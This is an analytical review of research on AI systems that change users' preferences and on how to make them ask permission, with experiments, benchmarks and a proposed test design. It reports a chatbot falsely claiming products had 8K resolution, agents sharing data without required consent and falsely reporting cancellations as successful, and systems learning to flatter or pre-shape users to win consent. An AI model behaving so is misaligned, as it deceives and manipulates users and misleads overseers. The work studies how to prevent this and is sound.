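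In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers on which of three products to buy. It could see each product's price and eight features, which the customer could learn only by asking. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Simulated customers provided 10,000 comparisons for training. When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution that two of the products had it, though neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback admitted that none did.

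Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. This is good evidence that hindsight reduces the reward for deception. But the customers had fixed requirements, and the theory behind the method also assumes that people's preferences stay the same. If the influence changes what someone wants, hindsight has the same weakness as the final reward, because Bob would look back on his conversion and approve.

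The system could instead use the simulated outcome to ask for permission. Before influencing Bob, it would show him a simulation of the person he would become and let him decide. During training, simulated users could make the same decision, and the chatbot would earn reward for a change only if the user had accepted it beforehand, after seeing the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues keep the simulation independent of what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting it. This independence would matter even more here, because a system that could influence the simulation could make any change look attractive.

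### Written principles

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as in Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. One way to use such a document is Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges replies against the written principles and the developer trains a reward model on those judgements.

A principle against manipulation does not necessarily lead a model to ask permission. The model can comply by leaving people's preferences alone, or it can reason that its influence is harmless, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues often did. To reward asking, the document would need a more specific rule, such as one to ask before trying to influence what the user wants.

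Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training a model whose only goal is to help a designated person guide and correct it. Such a model would seek guidance before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. If its user told it to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask over what period and by what methods. They suggest training it partly on short stories labelled by whether the agent behaves as intended. The paper is a research plan and reports no results.

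Stories about changing preferences would need different labels from stories about objects. In one of their examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open, closes it to save the food and then tells its user, who can easily open it again. Acting first and reporting afterwards works here because the user can still judge whether the agent was right. Changing the user's preferences may alter that judgement. A story in which an assistant makes someone fond of mushrooms and then tells them should therefore count as a bad example, even if the person could reverse the change.

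### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to train an AI system to get consent before it changes what people want. The training experiments by Zhang, Wu, Liang and their colleagues all give the user a fixed goal. They therefore show that developers can train models to ask useful questions and give honest advice, but not that the same methods would teach a model to ask permission and obey the answer.

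Such an experiment could build on Williams and colleagues' simulations of undecided users who come to enjoy a harmful step once a chatbot has talked them into it. A researcher could give each user a hidden view on whether they would accept the change, then train one chatbot on the users' ratings alone and another on the same ratings minus a penalty for influence without permission. Varying the penalty and the length of the conversations would show whether language models have thresholds like those in Bob's case.

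### Too many questions

Constant requests for consent soon become a burden. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that the main alternative in today's commercial AI agents is to let an AI model decide what to allow, and that users cannot always control that model.

Even a fairly low rate of false alarms would make most questions unnecessary, because influence worth asking about is presumably rare. Suppose it arises in 10 of every 1,000 conversations, and a chatbot is as good at spotting it as the *CollabLLM* model was at spotting ambiguity. The chatbot would ask in 5 of those 10 conversations and in about 274 of the other 990, so about 98% of its questions would be unnecessary.

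A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. It is more promising to group many small influences into one standing permission, or to let each person choose when the system should ask. People in the *PrivacySIM* survey, for example, could have the assistant ask again next time. A system could also predict people's answers and ask only when it is unsure, but it would then change people based on a guess about their answer.

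### Weak forecasts

A system cannot ask about a change it does not foresee. If developers train its forecasts along with the rest of the system to maximise reward, they encourage it to forecast no change, because that forecast never leads to a question or a penalty. They should train the forecasts separately, purely for accuracy, and base the penalty on how far people's preferences actually moved.

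Measuring actual changes is also unreliable, so the penalty must be larger. If the developer detects unauthorised influence only one time in ten, the expected penalty is only a tenth of $\lambda$. In the ten-step example, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 7,000 to make the system obey a refusal. A hard constraint has the same problem, since training can exclude only the violations that someone detects.

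Asking is still useful when forecasts are poor, since people can consent to an uncertain effect if they know it is uncertain, as patients do. A company could first try a new feature on volunteers who agree to an unknown effect, measure how their preferences change, and use the results to describe the effect to everyone else. This would work better for changes that appear within weeks than for those that take years.

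### Commercial interest

The company that sells the system also chooses the penalty, the threshold and the wording of the question. In Bob's case, asking and obeying the answer reduces the average reward from 860 to 265, a loss of 69%. If reward stands for clicks that bring in advertising money, few companies would accept that loss voluntarily. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial pressure will often conflict with users' well-being.

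The conflict is smaller when bad influence also hurts the seller. In the shopping study, the 64% of regretted purchases could lead to many refunds, and people who wrote documents with *CollabLLM* were more satisfied with an assistant that asked questions. So companies that sell advice or software have some reason to train systems that ask customers what they want. They have less reason to train systems that ask before changing those wants, because a customer who has come to like the result will not request a refund.

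## When the question itself influences the answer, and how to test for it

If the penalty for unauthorised influence is high enough, a system will ask people for permission and obey their answers. But it then earns its reward from those who say yes, so it has an incentive to get more people to say yes.

In the ten-step example, 30% of users welcome the influence, and each of them yields a reward of 900 after agreeing. If additional people agree and also come to welcome the influence, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 9 to the average reward. If they agree but still score the first conspiracy theory −100, each point adds 7. Doubling acceptance to 60% would therefore raise the average from 265 to between 475 and 535. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to influence without permission.

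The system then has an incentive to learn which wording, timing and flattery win users over. If it spends a step flattering users before the question, it loses a step of reward later, but it gains overall if the flattery wins over more than 5 additional users in every 100. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to pick out gullible users, so a system might also learn whom to flatter.

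Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is indirectly rewarded when a user enters the correct password, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it. The wording of a request for consent can similarly lead the user to a particular answer. For example, few people would recognise "Shall I show you what the newspapers leave out?" as a request to show Bob conspiracy theories.

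### Changing the preferences behind the answer

A system can also change the preferences that people consult when they decide whether to agree. Suppose someone dislikes mushrooms and is happy to go on disliking them. An assistant could spend a few weeks mentioning mushroom dishes that their friends enjoy, and ask for permission only once the person has begun to feel left out. The person's agreement would be sincere and match their meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin warned about this loophole but left open how easy it would be to exploit.

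Even slow preparation could earn the system more than asking honestly. Suppose the system earns nothing while preparing a user, but every user welcomes the influence by the end of the preparation. In the ten-step example, the system could spend six steps on preparation and still earn 295, compared with 265 for asking honestly. Over 100 steps, it could spend 69 on preparation and still earn more.

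A developer could require permission for changes to meta-preferences as well. But people would base that permission on further preferences, which the system could also change, and Ashton and Franklin put no limit on the number of levels. One way to stop this regress is to record people's meta-preferences before they first use the system. If users' meta-preferences later shift more than those of people who don't use it, the developer can treat the difference as unauthorised influence.

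### How a question changes the answer

Some researchers change people's answers on purpose. Algorithms that learn from human comparisons assume that people choose according to a particular rule, and they learn badly if people follow a different one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to follow the assumed rule.

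Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid, losing points as it moves and gaining them for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They then chose between pairs of short paths. Their choices were compared with two rules, one favouring the path that has scored more points so far and the other favouring the path that reflects better decisions, even if the points come later. The table shows how often people's choices agreed with each rule, with and without an intervention to promote that rule.

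| Intervention | People per group | Points so far | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure for each path | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching people the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule in one game, testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

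In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking other participants "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with the points rule by ten percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not increase agreement with the other rule, which people already tended to follow. In a variant that involved chance, a question designed to promote one rule significantly promoted another, so the effects of a new wording can be hard to predict.

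These were small groups judging a game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had told everyone how the points worked. They aimed to change how people expressed their preferences, not what they wanted. This suggests that a system asking for consent could get a different answer without changing the person at all. People who had learned the points rule followed it about three quarters of the time, but when asked how often they agreed with it, their average rating was only 4.2 out of 7. If rewording a request for consent also raised acceptance by ten percentage points, the system in the ten-step example would gain 70 to 90, over a quarter of what it earns by asking honestly.

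Questions can also affect what people do later. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests in which researchers asked some people whether they intended or expected to do something. Asking had a small positive effect on the behaviour (0.24 standard deviations), and the effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour. In one study, asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

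This finding is disputed. In a commentary on that analysis, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) note that their own systematic review reached a different conclusion, and they see a limited case for using such questions in public health. If the effect is real, though, asking "Would you like to enjoy exercise more?" may already encourage someone slightly, whatever they answer.

### Consent prompts and permission requests

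The layout of a request matters as well as its wording. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly varied the banners asking website visitors to accept cookies. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to reach.

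People also tend to trust an assistant's claims about what it needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 203 Americans who imagined training a personal assistant. A quarter of the survey's permission questions included data that the task did not require, and every question warned that the assistant might ask for too much. People agreed to share the unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still agreed about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. They were more careful with sensitive details such as social security numbers.

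Wu, Yang and colleagues also built a model that predicted people's permission decisions with 85% accuracy. Such predictions could reduce the number of questions people are asked, but a system rewarded for getting consent could also use them to ask whoever is most likely to say yes, at the time they are most likely to say it.

Frequent requests for permission make the answers less informative. *How Agents Ask for Permission* notes that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that users can start approving them out of habit.

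*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) casts doubt on whether standing rules solve this problem. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those an AI model referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

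The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. People who had chosen "never" received no such requests, which may explain part of the gap. But the third group also let more of the excessive actions through overall (60%), and users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went through. All three groups felt about equally in control. Recruitment for the third group continued after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

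All these studies concern data, purchases and other actions, which people can judge more easily than a change in their own tastes. There is no obvious reason to expect people to be more careful about a change in their tastes.

### Taking the wording away from the system

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the system write the request. Amazon's Alexa does something similar when another company's app wants a user's personal data. The app explains why it needs the data, then Alexa reads out a standard question and tells the user to answer "I approve" or "no".

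*Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) describes several weaknesses of this procedure. Users have eight seconds to respond, and little information fits into a spoken request. The app's explanation and the standard question also sound the same, so users can't tell which words come from a source they trust. A fixed question offers little protection if the system can say anything just before it. It would be safer to put the request on a separate screen, with no time limit, at a time the system doesn't choose.

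No wording is perfectly neutral, so a fixed question may still favour one answer. But the system can't keep adjusting the wording to get more people to agree.

Someone else could also answer on the user's behalf. Seymour and colleagues cite research on letting people delegate consent decisions to a third party, which found that about half of people still wanted to decide for themselves. They also warn of "consent theatre", in which companies that profit from consent design the whole experience to get it. A third party chosen by the company would have the same problem.

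### Removing the reward for a yes

A developer could instead give the system credit for a refusal, so that it no longer gains by turning a no into a yes. In the ten-step example, a yes yields 900 from someone who welcomes the influence and 700 from someone who doesn't. If each refusal earns a credit of 800, the system earns 100 more from a yes than a no with the first person, and 100 more from a no than a yes with the second. It therefore earns the most when people answer according to their actual wishes. It also has no reason to ignore a refusal, because doing so would earn 700 instead of 800.

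The AI would also no longer gain from preparing users to agree, because even a single step of preparation would reduce the value of a yes to 800, the same as a refusal. Influencing everyone without asking would still yield slightly more than asking and obeying the answer (860 against 825), so the developer would need to keep a small penalty.

The credit has to be about right, though. With a credit of 600, the system would again gain from talking reluctant people into agreeing, and with a credit of 1,000 it would gain from frightening willing people into refusing. Developers of real systems seldom know what each answer is worth. They would also have to give the credit only once per person, or the system could propose one unwelcome change after another and collect a credit for each refusal.

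### Checking the request afterwards

The request should include a forecast of how the person will change, so that the developer can compare it with what happens. If the system loses reward for inaccurate forecasts, it has less to gain from making a large change sound small. But it could also make a forecast come true by pushing people towards it. Someone who agreed to "a mild interest" in opera might have developed a strong one, or none, if the system had not been trying to match its prediction. This is another reason to train the forecasts separately and not to reward the system when they come true.

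A cooling-off period gives people time to reconsider before the influence begins. It would help against temporary effects, such as the one Rahman and colleagues found after conversations with chatbots, but less against lasting ones, such as the changed moral judgements in the study by Teng and colleagues.

People could also review their decision later. Seymour and colleagues mention a suggestion to adopt a practice from BDSM communities, where partners check in periodically about whether an interaction still meets their expectations. A review can reveal regret, but Alice would have approved of her assistant at every check-in. It would be more informative to show her what she had wanted before she first used the assistant and ask her to explain the difference. She would then know that her outlook had changed, even if she still preferred the new one.

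### Whether assistants ask when they should

These remedies only help if the system asks. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests whether AI agents that book and buy things for a user ask at the right times. Programs play both the user and a commercial platform that tries to steer the agent. The benchmark has 192 booking situations in ten versions each, for a total of 1,920 scenarios. One version is a control, and the others each change one thing, such as adding a countdown timer or leaving the user's wishes unclear. Another 288 scenarios involve cancelling a service.

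The user's instructions specify when the agent must ask. For example, the agent needs consent to share two particular personal details, and sometimes needs approval for prices above a limit. The benchmark counts necessary and unnecessary questions separately, so an agent can't do well on both measures by asking about everything.

Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. The models asked between 6% and 82% of the necessary questions. In 22% of the control episodes, they shared a detail without first getting the consent the user required. Across all versions, the service needed the detail in 97.9% of these violations, so the models were usually right about what to share but left the user out of the decision. An assistant would make the same mistake if it changed someone's tastes because it had correctly guessed that they would agree.

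When the user's notes said a preference was undecided and told the agent to ask before booking, agents asked first in only 46% of episodes. Changing the prompt made little difference. For two models, Liu added an instruction to ask when unsure, which raised overall success by 3 and 4 percentage points, gains that could be due to chance. An instruction not to bother the user lowered success by 4 points in both models. No prompt or filter eliminated the consent violations.

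A simple rule-based program, by contrast, asked every necessary question and no unnecessary ones. This supports building requests for consent into the software around a model instead of relying on the model to make them. The more successful models also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so improving how models ask need not increase interruptions.

The cancellation scenarios show the value of clearly refusing offers in advance. When the user had ruled out special offers, none of the agents accepted an offer or a pause in 1,343 episodes where the platform obstructed the cancellation. Without that instruction, they accepted one in 168 of 1,343. In 184 of the 440 obstructed episodes that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user the cancellation had succeeded. A record of what someone agreed to should therefore come from the system's logs rather than the agent's account.

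The benchmark's simulated user always answers correctly, however the agent words the question, so an agent gains nothing by biasing it. This tests whether agents ask, but not whether they influence the answer. A researcher could add simulated users who are more likely to agree when flattered or under time pressure, then train an agent to see whether it learns to flatter or rush them.

### A test for preference-change consent

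Testing whether a system influences the answer ultimately requires real people. The change should be harmless and easy to describe, such as coming to enjoy an unfamiliar kind of music. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to three groups. One would have no contact with the assistant, one would receive a request written by the researchers, and one would receive a request that the assistant words and times itself. All volunteers would know that the study might affect their tastes. The test could run as follows:

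1. Before any contact, the researchers ask people what music they like, whether they would like their tastes to change, and whether they would accept the change in question. They skip these questions for a random half of the no-contact group, because asking may itself have an effect.
2. The other two groups use the assistant for several weeks. Just before the request, the researchers again ask a random part of each group, including the no-contact group, whether they would like their tastes to change.
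3. The assistant makes its request and has to obey the answer. The researchers use several wordings in their group, some favouring yes and some favouring no, to see how much the answers vary.
4. A month later, the researchers measure everyone's tastes. They do so again six months after the assistant has been switched off.

The assistant would fail the test if users agreed more often to its own wording of the request than to the researchers' balanced wordings, especially if the gap grew as training continued. It would also fail if, before it asked, its users had become more eager to change than the no-contact group, because that would suggest it had prepared them to agree.

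The assistant should not change the tastes of people who refuse. People who refuse are not a random sample, so the researchers should compare them with people in the no-contact group who gave similar answers at the start. If the refusers' tastes changed more than those of the comparison group, the assistant failed to respect their answer. With people who agreed, the assistant failed if their tastes changed clearly more than the request had described, or in a different way. Each of these should count as a failure even if the person later approves of the change.

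Equal rates of agreement would not be enough to pass, because an assistant could talk some people into a change and others out of it without affecting the total. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a chess program can reverse its goal without changing the odds. To detect this, the researchers should compare each person's answer with the one they gave before contact. Some people will change their minds anyway, as Keswani and colleagues found with moral judgements, so the group given the researchers' wording would show how many reversals to expect.

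A small trial could easily miss a bias worth exploiting. With about 350 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 30% to 40%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 33%, they would need almost 3,800 per group. In the ten-step example, those three points are still worth 21 to 27 in average reward. A company with millions of users could train a system on differences that small, and could also afford a trial large enough to detect them.
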